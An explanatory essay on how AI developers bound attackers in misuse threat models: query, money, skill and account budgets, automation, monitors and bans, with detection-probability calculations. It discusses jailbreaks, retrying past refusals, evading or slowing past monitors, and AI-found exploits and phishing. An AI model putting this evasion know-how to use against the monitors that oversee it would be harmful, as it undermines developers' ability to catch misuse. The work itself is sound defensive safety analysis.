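# Bounded attackers in AI misuse threat models: query budgets, automation and human effort

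## What it means to set limits on an attacker

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models, which answer written requests and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Most customers use them for ordinary work, but some will try to use them to hurt people. Developers worry most about models helping with biological or chemical weapons and large-scale computer crime. Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm.

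Anyone judging whether a model is safe to sell has to decide what sort of attacker to plan for. They record that decision in a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what the attackers want and what they have to work with. A bounded attacker is assumed to have no more than a stated maximum of each resource: queries (requests to the model), money, time, skill and accounts.

Safeguards are everything a developer does to stop misuse of a model once customers can reach it. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. A monitor is a separate classifier or model that checks requests and answers for misuse. Identity checks ("know your customer", or KYC) tie an account to a real person, such as with a passport, so that a banned user can't simply open another one. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers test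 how well their safeguards hold with red teams, people who attack the system for them and report what worked.

### Where the question came from

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models, Aidan O'Gara argued that adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave properly on inputs designed to make it fail, matters for catastrophic misuse. He thought more people should work on it because users could still jailbreak the best models and a decade of research had produced few lasting defences. Ryan Greenblatt answered in a comment and then, in January 2024, at greater length in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. He agreed that robust models would make misuse easier to prevent, but he didn't think a developer needed them.

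Greenblatt assumed that a small team trying to build a biological weapon without top experts would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, which he put at hundreds of queries at least and possibly thousands. Each query passes through several different monitors, and human experts read the most suspicious queries. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the developer bans the user permanently and refers the case to the FBI. Attackers therefore can't practise much against the real system, and even a monitor that catches only a small share of harmful queries will probably catch someone who has to send a hundred of them.

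Greenblatt acknowledged that the plan fails if a user can jailbreak the model and also consistently fool the monitors. The argument depends mainly on how likely that is for someone who gets few tries. The plan also covers only models that a developer serves to customers, because an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, comes with no monitor and no account to ban.

### Two claims about safety

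O'Gara's worry corresponds to the no-input claim, which is that no input makes the model do harm. Greenblatt's answer corresponds to the budget claim, which is that no attacker with budget B causes the harm with probability above e.

The no-input claim describes a model, while the budget claim describes a whole service, including its monitors, auditors and bans. A single working jailbreak refutes the no-input claim, however hard it was to find and whoever found it. The budget claim can still hold if the service bans people who use the jailbreak before they get enough help. But because the budget claim concerns harm in the world, it can fail even when every answer looks innocent, since an attacker might combine innocent pieces to cause harm.

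B is a list:

B = (queries, money, hours, skill, accounts)

A developer might claim that nobody with 500 queries, $30,000, three months of one person's time, no training in the field and two accounts has more than a 1% chance of causing the harm (these numbers are invented). Omitting any of these terms makes the claim either much stronger than the developer meant or too vague to test. The 1% also applies to each attacker. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance, the expected number of successes is one, so a threat model needs a rough estimate of how many people will try.

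### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers made a similar move in the 1990s with concrete security, which lists the attacker's resources and gives the best chance of success that those resources allow. The existing theory called a scheme secure if every attacker with "polynomial" running time had only a "negligible" chance of breaking it. Those terms describe how difficulty grows as keys get longer, so an engineer can't use them to decide whether a particular key is long enough. Bellare (1999) wrote in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* that practitioners need numbers, such as how many cycles of computation a scheme can withstand.

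Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, the full version of a 1997 conference paper, define this through a game. The attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length. A machine that holds the secret key encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair, and the attacker has to work out which. The attacker's advantage is the probability of answering "right" when the machine is encrypting the right-hand messages, minus the probability of answering "right" when it is encrypting the left-hand ones. Blind guessing scores zero. The security of the scheme is then a maximum:

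Adv(t, q, μ) = the largest advantage of any attacker that runs for time t, makes at most q queries and handles at most μ bits of text in those queries

Earlier authors counted only t, on the grounds that an attacker can't make more queries than it has time for. Bellare and colleagues count the resources separately because getting the target to encrypt something is usually harder in practice than running a computation at home. AI misuse has the same asymmetry. Someone can experiment for weeks against a model on their own machine without anyone noticing, but a developer can monitor every query to its service. Greenblatt's plan for testing safeguards accounts for this by allowing the red team to build a mock-up of the defences from open-source models and practise on it before attacking the real ones.

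A worked case shows what the numbers buy. Bellare considers a message authentication code, a tag that lets the recipient check who sent a message and that nobody altered it. For one common design, an attacker who has seen q tagged messages can forge a new tag with probability at most

ε + (3q²n² + 1) / 2^l

where n is the number of blocks in a message, l is the block length in bits and ε is the chance of detecting a weakness in the underlying cipher. Set ε aside and take 64-bit blocks and one-block messages. After about a million messages (2^20) the bound is roughly two in ten million. After about a billion (2^30) it is 19%. A thousand times more messages makes the bound about a million times worse, since q enters as a square, and a designer who knows this can decide how much traffic to allow under one key.

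As in cryptography, an attacker's success in AI misuse depends on several separate resources and counts only as an improvement over a baseline. The baseline in cryptography is guessing, while in misuse it is what the attacker could have done without the model. The improvement over that baseline is called uplift.

The proof of Bellare's bound does not carry over to language models. It rests on a reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into an attack on the cipher underneath, and nobody has such a reduction for a language model. Cryptographers also know of attacks that come close to the bound, which leaves little room for better ones. A successful red team shows that e is at least a certain size, but no theorem gives an upper limit. The e in an AI safety claim is therefore an estimate, and a bad red team will make that estimate too low.

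### Why language models are harder to bound than image classifiers

Machine learning researchers once had a standard limit on attackers, which restricted how much they could change the input. An attacker on an image classifier could change each pixel by, for example, at most 8 parts in 255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the limit was meant to keep the picture looking the same, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. The limit also let researchers compare defences on equal terms. Resisting such small changes was never enough to make a classifier secure, and even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

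That reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks. Instructions for a weapon are harmful however the request was worded, so closeness between inputs is irrelevant, and researchers nearly always let the attacker send anything. Rando and colleagues describe further difficulties. Researchers can count misclassified images, but deciding whether an output is harmful takes judgement, which they often leave to another language model. The strongest attacks on language models tend to come from human experts, so a defender can't find the worst case by running an automated search. Developers also patch their models without notice, so last month's result may describe a system that no longer exists.

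A budget gets around the missing input limit by allowing any input but restricting the resources an attacker can use to find it. The other difficulties remain and must be dealt with one at a time. The fullest attempt is by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses less than some stated level of risk, and theirs concerns a hypothetical developer. Because "harmful" is vague, they grade each answer on a scale from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the same model with its safeguards off. To deal with patching, they have the developer keep testing after release. They accept the reliance on human experts and use the red team's working hours to measure how strong the safeguards are.

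### What each unit measures

The number of queries measures an attacker's exposure, because each query gives a monitor a chance to notice something. Greenblatt built his argument on queries for this reason. The count is a poor measure of how much help the attacker received, since a query can be one line or a hundred pages long. It would be worth recording the amount of text as well, as cryptographers do. The number of queries a harm requires is also uncertain. Redwood Research mentions a rival view in which somewhere between 1 and 30 very good answers would already be dangerous. Greenblatt doubted this, though he wrote that it might be a crux. If that view is right, a query budget in the hundreds offers little protection.

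Money is the easiest limit to specify but the hardest to separate from the others, because an attacker can use it to buy accounts, someone else's expertise or a jailbreak that a stranger found. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer monitors the black market and buys up jailbreaks whose price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. This is a sensible precaution, but it also shows that a $30,000 budget doesn't set a fixed limit on an attacker, since what it buys depends on current prices.

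Clymer and colleagues mainly measure an attacker's effort in hours of a person's time. They record how long each red-team member spends evading safeguards and how many harmful requests that member gets fulfilled, and they convert bans into time by asking how long it takes to get a new account. This measure is useful because many attackers give up, so a safeguard that adds three months of tedious work may stop most of them even if it can be broken. But an hour of an expert's time is not equivalent to an hour of a beginner's, and hours of human effort no longer reflect the amount of work done once the model can carry on by itself overnight.

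Skill can't be counted, and it comes in at least two kinds: knowledge of the harmful field and the ability to get around safeguards. A good chemist may be bad at jailbreaking. The model supplies some of the field knowledge, which is the reason for concern, so a limit on skill in a threat model has to refer to the skill attackers already have. Attackers can also use jailbreaks that others have found. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so it needs to be found only once, and Clymer and colleagues define it as automatic or trivial for a person to apply. Once someone publishes one, a limit on the attacker's own jailbreaking skill means very little.

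The number of accounts an attacker can open determines how many times they can be caught and start again. If identity checks are strict, that number may be close to one, and each suspicious query puts the whole attempt at risk. If anyone can sign up with an email address, a ban is only a minor setback. Redwood Research concedes that a developer might not be able to require identity checks on its main service, and that bans would then be much less effective. Counting accounts also leaves out anything the attacker does with another company's model.

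An attacker can exchange one of these resources for another, so a threat model must set their limits together. Limiting an attacker with $30,000 to one account makes no sense if accounts sell for $50.

### From queries to model steps

In early 2024, a query usually meant one question and one answer, and a person read the answer and decided what to do next. Misuse carried out this way is called hand-run misuse. In automated misuse, software or the model itself carries the work from step to step. An agent, which is a model that can run commands, look at the results and continue, makes this easy because a single instruction can set off thousands of model steps (individual calls or actions by the model). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model, if suitably equipped, can discover new security holes in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to use them "without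 a person guiding each step."

Old query limits stop working once each query can do much more of an attacker's work. For computer crime, Redwood Research suggested that keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal use below 100,000 queries. If each of those queries saved a hacker one minute, the total would be about 1,700 hours, less than one working year. If each query instead started an agent that did two hours of a hacker's work, the same limit would permit 200,000 hours of labour, or around a hundred working years, which is 120 times as much. Both durations are illustrative and don't come from Redwood Research.

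Counting model steps restores the upper limit on the attacker and also shows how many chances the defender has to notice misuse. If an agent takes a thousand steps on each instruction and the monitor checks every step, a hundred instructions give it a hundred thousand chances. That figure probably overstates the defender's advantage, because steps in the same run resemble each other, so a monitor that misses one is likely to miss the next for the same reason. Many steps in a computer intrusion also look like ordinary programming.

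Speed is a separate problem. Greenblatt's scheme relies on people to read suspicious queries, and he suggested pausing users who had many queries waiting for review. That pause was optional with a chatbot, but an agent can finish the job in an afternoon, so pausing may be the only way to make human review useful. A budget for current systems should therefore state how many instructions a person writes, how many model steps those instructions may set off, and how often the monitor checks activity.

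### Who the attacker is

Threat models usually group these limits into a few types of attacker: a novice working alone, an organised group and a state. The choice of attacker matters as much as any property of the AI model. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out that the likelihood of misuse depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved, which are all hard to determine. Observed cases help, but they are a skewed sample because people who misuse a model try to hide it.

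The novice gets the most attention, but sources define even this term differently. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as a "lone wolf", an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards, uses the word differently. Its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns meaningful help to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide.

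| | Clymer and colleagues | OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry | Redwood Research on bioterrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | one | no number | a small team |
| Skill | little or no experience in the field | basic relevant technical background | below top experts |
| Money | under $30,000 | no figure | no figure |
| Time | more than two weeks on the attempt | no figure | many hours of advice from the model |
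| Queries | no figure | no figure | hundreds, possibly thousands, for the harm to succeed |

A biology graduate with $20,000 is a novice by OpenAI's definition but arguably not by that of Clymer and colleagues. This difference matters because a graduate can judge whether an answer makes sense, which a complete beginner often can't do. Testing with a red team of beginners would therefore tell a developer little about the graduate. OpenAI's definition may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework in August 2026.

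Organised groups matter most for computer crime. Redwood Research notes that thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so unless models become massively superhuman, the benefit they offer these people is cheaper labour. For this class of attacker, a limit on each individual is less useful than a combined limit on everyone. The figure of 100,000 queries was a combined limit.

Limits are least useful when the attacker is a state. A state can hire the experts a novice lacks, wait for years and, if it's rich enough, train its own model with no safeguards. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues handles everyone above the novice with a separate claim, that the assistant cannot pose the risk in question except by helping novices along one particular pathway. This is easiest to believe when the model knows only what experts already know, since experts then gain little from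 it. It is harder to believe for a model at the higher of the two thresholds in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which defines "High" as capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" as those that could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI has placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. A model that opens new pathways can help professional crews and intelligence services as well as lone beginners, so a threat model that assumes an attacker with $30,000 and no experience leaves out some of the people with the most to gain.

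## Deciding whether a harm requires automation

Before setting a budget, a developer has to work out whether the harm requires automation, because the limits that matter most depend on the harm. A cap on bulk use is a good defence against a fraud that takes a million requests, but it does nothing to stop someone who needs only fifty good answers to build a weapon.

A harm requires automation for a particular attacker if causing it by hand with the model would take more time than the attacker has. It also requires automation if working by hand with the model would take as much effort as working without it, because the model then adds nothing.

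### What the model supplies

Harms are easiest to sort by what the attacker gets from the model. This might be a few decisive answers, expert advice over a long period, cheap labour or an operation that the model runs from start to finish.

| What the model supplies | Requests assumed in 2024 | Time for one person at 240 requests a day | Does the harm require automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few decisive answers | 1 to 30 | an hour at most | No |
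| Sustained expert advice | hundreds to thousands | a day or so to a few weeks | No |
| Cheap labour | 100,000 or more | at least 417 working days | Usually |
| A whole operation | no figure | depends on the number of model steps | Yes, if the attacker couldn't direct the work |

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, assumed the request figures in January 2024 without measuring them, and wrote that he was not a biosecurity expert. He didn't discuss whole operations, which agents have since made more practical. At 240 requests a day, a person working eight hours has two minutes to write each request, read the answer and act on it. That is fast, since acting on a single answer can take days.

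A developer can then sort a harm in four steps:

1. Write down what the attacker would lack without the model.
2. Estimate how many requests would fill that gap and how many minutes a person would spend on each.
3. Divide the total time by the number of people and compare the result with the time they have.
4. Compare the total with the time the same people would have needed without the model.

The fourth step is easy to forget. A large enough group can type almost any number of requests, but this doesn't help if the typing takes as long as the work it replaces.

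### The labour-cost argument

Greenblatt treats computer crime differently from biology because thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than they are adds harm mainly by making their work cheaper. This implies, though Greenblatt doesn't say so, that the model has to save more hours of human work than it takes to use. Someone who writes every request and acts on every answer is still spending those hours.

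His limit of 100,000 queries for $100 million of damage is equivalent to $1,000 of damage per query, which is a lot for one chat message. If a message saves a hacker one minute, the hacker's time would have to be worth $60,000 an hour. If the query instead starts an agent that does two hours of work, the figure is $500 an hour, which is high but not absurd. The limit was therefore probably very cautious for the chatbots of 2024.

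Nor does a count of 100,000 show that the harm requires automation. One person would need 417 working days to send that many queries, but five people could do it in about 84. A criminal gang can manage that. They would still have spent 417 days of labour between them, or about 3,300 hours, and whether this was worthwhile depends on how much work each answer did:

hours saved = N × (h − m) / 60

N is the number of requests, h is the minutes of work that each answer replaces, and m is the minutes a person spends handling each answer. If the gang makes 100,000 requests and spends two minutes handling each answer, it loses about 1,700 hours when each answer replaces one minute of work, but saves 30,000 hours when each replaces twenty minutes.

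The labour-cost argument, that handling every request by hand cancels the benefit, holds only when each answer saves little work. As models do more per request, a person can handle every request and still save a great deal of labour. But a request that replaces hours of work is usually an instruction to an agent, which carries out the intermediate steps without anyone handling them. The automation then happens within a single request, which is another reason to count model steps.

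Wages complicate this further. Suppose a beginner paid $10 an hour can use a model to do the work of a specialist paid $100 an hour (invented figures). The gang saves money even if the beginner takes several times as long. Here the model supplies skill, so the harm belongs with those that require sustained advice rather than automation.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out much of the economics of automating attacks before language models were capable. He distinguished scalable attacks, such as spam, where reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, from non-scalable ones, such as a con that takes an hour per victim, where the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Herley (2016) concludes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attack doesn't scale unless the attacker can automate it completely.

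Automated attacks can reach far more people than manual ones for the same money. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, takes a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumes that it broke even. For $2,800, an attacker who spends an hour at the minimum wage on each target could reach 386 people. To match the spammer's income, she would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per target. Better messages alone won't make up the difference. In an experiment Herley cites, personal messages fooled 72% of people and generic ones fooled 16%, an improvement of only 4.5 times. The attacker therefore has to recognise and choose victims who are worth far more than average.

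Profitable victims are hard for an attacker to recognise. If d is the share of people who would be profitable victims and T is the share of attacks that must succeed for her to make money, the signs she uses to choose targets must be at least T/d times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the signs must be 500 times as common.

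Cheap labour changes this calculation. If a model cuts the cost of each attempt to a hundredth, the attacker can afford a success rate of one in 2,000, and the signs need to be only five times as common. Probably the most important effect of automation on financial crime is that criminals can spend a few cents on a model to target people who were never worth an hour of their own time. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This works now and then, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they were worth.

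Looking people up has since become cheap. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, compared with 10.0% for emails personalised by a model and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand. The automated personalisation cost about $0.03 per email, or roughly 50 cents for each additional click over the generic emails.

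A cost of three cents per personalised email would still have ruined Herley's spammer, who could afford at most $0.00002 more per email. An attacker can afford it when targeting employees of a large institution, who are worth more to a criminal than the average spam recipient. The total cost still rises with every target, so the attack remains non-scalable by Herley's definition. But the targeted attacker needed an hour of minimum-wage work for each target, and the same money would now pay for about 240 personalised emails.

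Evidence on how much a person still adds is mixed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found click rates of 54% for fully automated emails, 56% when a person helped and 54% for human experts. With 101 participants in four groups, the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference. Czybik and colleagues used a much larger sample and found that hand-written messages did more than twice as well as automated ones. They ran models on their own machines and did not try to get the best possible results, so a stronger model might narrow the gap. A criminal could therefore automate messages to thousands of people and still write to the most valuable targets by hand. Because Czybik and colleagues ran their models locally, no developer could have counted the requests.

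Getting into a bank account is only one stage of stealing from it. Herley points out that stolen bank passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves needed "mules", people who forward the money in a form that the bank can't recover, and each mule could be used for only one or two transfers. Stealing ten times as many passwords earns little more if the number of mules stays the same. A threat model should apply the automation test to each stage of a crime, because a stage that still needs people limits how many crimes can be completed.

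All of this assumes the attacker has to make a profit. A terrorist group may be willing to lose money, and an intelligence service can spend months targeting one person. Such attackers are limited instead by time, skill and the risk of discovery.

### What automation costs the attacker

Automating an attack makes it easier to detect. Herley notes that an attack on millions of people alerts defenders and also attracts competitors. The developer can also notice automation in an account's traffic. An account that sends 100,000 requests in a week is sending about ten a minute, day and night, which no person could do. Software also tends to send requests at regular intervals. An attacker can slow it down or add pauses, but that gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive. Volume and timing are still weak evidence of an attack by themselves, since many honest customers also automate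 their requests.

An automated attack also needs the model to keep complying. If a task has 50 steps and the model complies with each one 90% of the time, the chance of finishing without a refusal is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A simple script stops when it meets a refusal, but a person can think about what went wrong.

Retries make finishing much more likely. If the software can try each step twice, the chance of getting through a step rises to 99% and the chance of finishing rises to 61%. With three tries, the chance of finishing is 95%. An attacker who keeps trying until every step succeeds should expect between five and six refusals. Each refusal gives a monitor another chance to flag the account, so although a 10% refusal rate does little to stop the work, it may make detection much more likely. These figures assume that tries are independent, but a model that refuses a request once will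 often refuse it again for the same reason, which makes retries less useful.

Retrying works best when the software can tell whether it has succeeded. Wei argues in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that hacking is unusually well suited to retrying because a break-in either works or doesn't. His group at Princeton spent about $36 on computing to improve an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. He also distinguishes settings where failed attempts have lasting effects from those where the agent can start afresh. His work concerns models that an attacker can modify, but on a developer's own service, failed attempts stay in the logs even when the target never notices them.

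### Biology, computer crime and AI research

Getting AI help with a biological weapon comes nowhere near requiring automation. At 240 requests a day, a thousand requests take about four days, and the 30 very good answers that some people worry about take an hour. In Greenblatt's scenario, a small team gets stuck and asks for advice that human experts would refuse to give. The questions arise as the physical work goes on, so the team has no reason to hurry. A developer can't expect to detect such people by their request volume and has to recognise a small number of requests by their content. A later section discusses a trial that tested whether such advice gets a beginner through the laboratory work.

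Whether a computer crime requires automation depends on both the crime and the attacker's skill. Fraud against large numbers of ordinary people requires it, for the reasons Herley gave. A skilled crew can break into one company without automation, although it would save them time. A beginner attempting the same break-in needs the model to run most of the operation, because they wouldn't know what to ask for next. State-backed hackers have also handed most steps of an espionage campaign to a model, though they presumably could have done the work themselves.

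Unauthorised AI research means using a developer's model to build more capable AI in breach of some rule, such as a future government pause. The people who could do this are already skilled, so they would mostly use the model for labour, such as writing code, running experiments and reading the results thousands of times. That requires automation unless the model produces one idea good enough to replace much of the work. Victims of mass fraud eventually complain, but secret research might have no victims until it had succeeded, so the developer's logs could be one of the few places to detect it. Inspecting a random sample of heavy users would help, but authorised researchers make the same requests, so the developer would also need to know who the customer was.

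### Persuasion

The best evidence suggests that volume matters to persuasion even within a single conversation, though persuasion may seem to depend more on talent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had paid time to prepare. After about eight more hours of coaching with the same AI, they were still 4.1 points behind.

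The researchers then limited the AI to replies of human length, written at human speed. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across humans and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

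The AI's advantage may persist even when a person handles each message. The experiment disabled copying and pasting, but a real propagandist could paste in the AI's long replies. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which of them mattered. If the number of claims is the main cause, as the researchers suspect, someone pasting replies by hand would keep much of the advantage in any one conversation.

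An attacker needs automation to reach a large audience. Holding 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes each would take a person about 23,000 hours, or nearly twelve working years. At a median of six turns per conversation, it would also take around 600,000 requests. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a campaign might have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep going back to them. The study also paid participants to talk, and getting strangers to spend 14 minutes in a political chat is much harder outside a study.

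Fraud is different, because a fraudster needs to succeed only once. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers on £140 an hour raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later, but by then a fraudster would already have the money. The sums were tiny and the charity was real, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings, but it suggests that someone pursuing a few rich victims could benefit from a model without automating anything.

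### When one answer is worth a whole campaign

The main objection to the labour-cost argument is that a sufficiently good model might give a criminal one answer worth more than 100,000 ordinary ones. The obvious candidate is a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Greenblatt's argument allows for this, since it applies only to models that aren't massively superhuman. That condition, easy to accept in January 2024, is much harder to accept now.

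*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for the objection. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw, went to bed, and had a working exploit (a means of using the flaw) the next morning. An earlier Anthropic model built exploits from a set of browser flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

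One automated search for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The total is therefore a fairer estimate of what it cost to find that flaw, although the search also produced several dozen other findings. Finding the flaw took a large automated search, even if the person in charge wrote very little. A budget that counts the person's instructions instead of model steps would leave out almost all of that work.

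A similar warning applies to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, in which the security company tested models on one critical browser flaw. An early attempt took 25 hours and $350 and didn't find it. Models found it for $43 in July 2026 and for about $4 in September. But Xint sells security testing, and its researchers knew the flaw was there, whereas a criminal also has to pay for searches that find nothing.

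Finding a flaw is also not the same as having something to attack with. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate these costs:

cost per usable flaw = (search + checking + proof that it is usable) / (reports × share that are real × share that are usable)

Checking has become less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that reviewers, most from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. The share that an attacker could use is less certain. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, and Carlini and colleagues thought that a flaw from another search, which cost about $10,000, would be hard to exploit.

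Market prices suggest that finished attacks are still scarce. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a working attack on an iPhone. The Russian security firm Bi.Zone reported in CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) that zero-day exploits for corporate equipment still started at $50,000 on the criminal market and that prices had been steady. Bi.Zone said this was because the known AI tools couldn't yet write a finished exploit, so criminals still had to pay specialists. That is hard to reconcile with what Mythos Preview did in April, unless criminals lacked access to anything as good. Anthropic had restricted that model to selected partners.

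Records of actual attacks so far suggest the same conclusion. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports a count by the company VulnCheck that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026. This rate of 1.3% is about the same as for flaws in general. But defenders found and published most of these flaws. A flaw that a criminal finds and keeps secret is counted only after someone notices the attack.

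The number of zero-days in use is therefore a better measure, and it has risen modestly. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google counted an average of 11 a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. Google's researchers thought that most of the overall growth in attacks came from flaws that were already public. They also thought criminals might be using AI to turn announcements and software fixes into attacks more quickly. One group was exploiting a flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were exploiting it within a week. If Google is right, AI has so far helped attackers mainly by speeding up ordinary work, which is consistent with the labour-cost argument.

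The objection still changes how a developer should set a budget. A $20,000 search fits within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a lone novice, so a threat model can't assume that only professional crews will find valuable flaws. Searches for these flaws need a separate entry, with a limit on model steps and an assumption that a single success may be enough. If the price of finding an unknown flaw falls as far as Xint's test suggests, even a strict limit on steps would allow many complete searches. The developer would then have to tell whether a search was meant for attack or defence, which is difficult when defenders run the same searches to fix their own software.

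## Calculating the chance of catching an attacker in time

Greenblatt's plan requires a monitor to catch the attacker in time even if it misses most harmful queries. Its chance of doing so depends mainly on how many harmful queries the attacker has to send.

### The formula

Let p be the detection rate, which is the share of harmful queries that the monitor flags, and let n be the number of harmful queries an attacker has to send. The monitor misses any one query with probability 1 − p. If its result on one query has no bearing on the next, it misses two with probability (1 − p)² and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it flags at least one is whatever remains:

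chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example Greenblatt worked out for Redwood Research, p is 5% and n is 100. Since 0.95^100 is about 0.6%, the service catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time. But this result depends heavily on n.

| Harmful queries the attacker needs | Chance of detection when p = 5% | Detection rate needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
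| 30 | 78.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.5% |

If 30 very good answers are enough to make a weapon feasible, more than a fifth of attackers get them before the monitor detects anything. If ten are enough, most attackers do. If one is enough, the monitor has to catch the request for it 99% of the time, so the developer again needs the robust models that Greenblatt hoped to do without.

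The attacker also gets answers before the first flag. If each query has a 5% chance of being flagged, the first flag comes on average at the 20th query, when the attacker already has 19 answers. A ban at that point prevents the harm only if 19 answers aren't enough to cause it.

By this calculation, large-scale computer crime is easier to catch because it takes more queries. An attacker who sends 5,000 queries has a 99.3% chance of being detected, even if the monitor flags only one query in a thousand.

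### Making one detection count

The formula assumes that a single detection ends the attempt, and most of Greenblatt's plan is meant to make that true. He would remove the riskiest biology from the main model's training data and offer it through a separate service that would require a passport and cost perhaps five times as much. The higher price would keep ordinary traffic away and help pay for human reviewers, and the passport would let the developer identify the user to the police.

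The monitors on this service would differ by design, which makes it hard for an attacker to find one wording that gets past all of them. One might use a weaker model than the one it monitors, and another an equally capable model. Some would check only the request, others only the answer, and some would receive a version of the text with parts removed or reworded. The drawback is that a monitor with less text to check is also worse at detecting ordinary misuse.

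Human experts would read the most suspicious queries and a few chosen at random. The service could automatically refuse a larger group, for example the most suspicious 2%, and send only the top 0.2% to a person. Redwood Research notes the drawback that each refusal gives an attacker something to adjust against. However, the adjusted queries can also help expose the attacker. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests that the system has already refused, as a strong sign that someone is working towards a jailbreak.

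The developer would ban users permanently for attempted jailbreaks as well as for bioterrorism, which limits how many wordings an attacker can try. If each try has a 5% chance of being flagged, an attacker who needs 24 tries to find a wording that works has a 71% chance of being flagged at least once.

Greenblatt would test the safeguards with several red teams, each including experts in biology and in language models. The safeguards pass if a team can't send about 50 varied harmful queries without a very high chance of detection. At p = 5%, that chance is 92%. If "very high" means 99%, the monitors need a detection rate of about 9% per query, which is stricter than the worked example's 5%.

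### The cost of human review

The detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless queries that the monitor also flags, because a monitor that flags everything would easily catch 5% of harmful queries. Greenblatt assumed a false positive rate of 0.1%, or 10,000 reviews a day on a service with 10 million daily queries. At five minutes each, they would take about 104 people working eight-hour days. For computer crime, where the monitors have to cover the main service, he suggested sending only 0.01% of queries to human reviewers, or 1,000 a day on the same traffic.

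Very few of the flagged queries would come from attackers. Suppose ten attackers each send 20 harmful queries a day. The monitor would flag ten of those 200 queries and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one review in a thousand would involve an attacker. Each of the 104 reviewers would see a real case about once every two working weeks, and people who almost never find anything tend to stop looking carefully. If reviewers recognise only half of the real cases, the effective detection rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching an attacker within a hundred queries falls from 99.4% to 92%.

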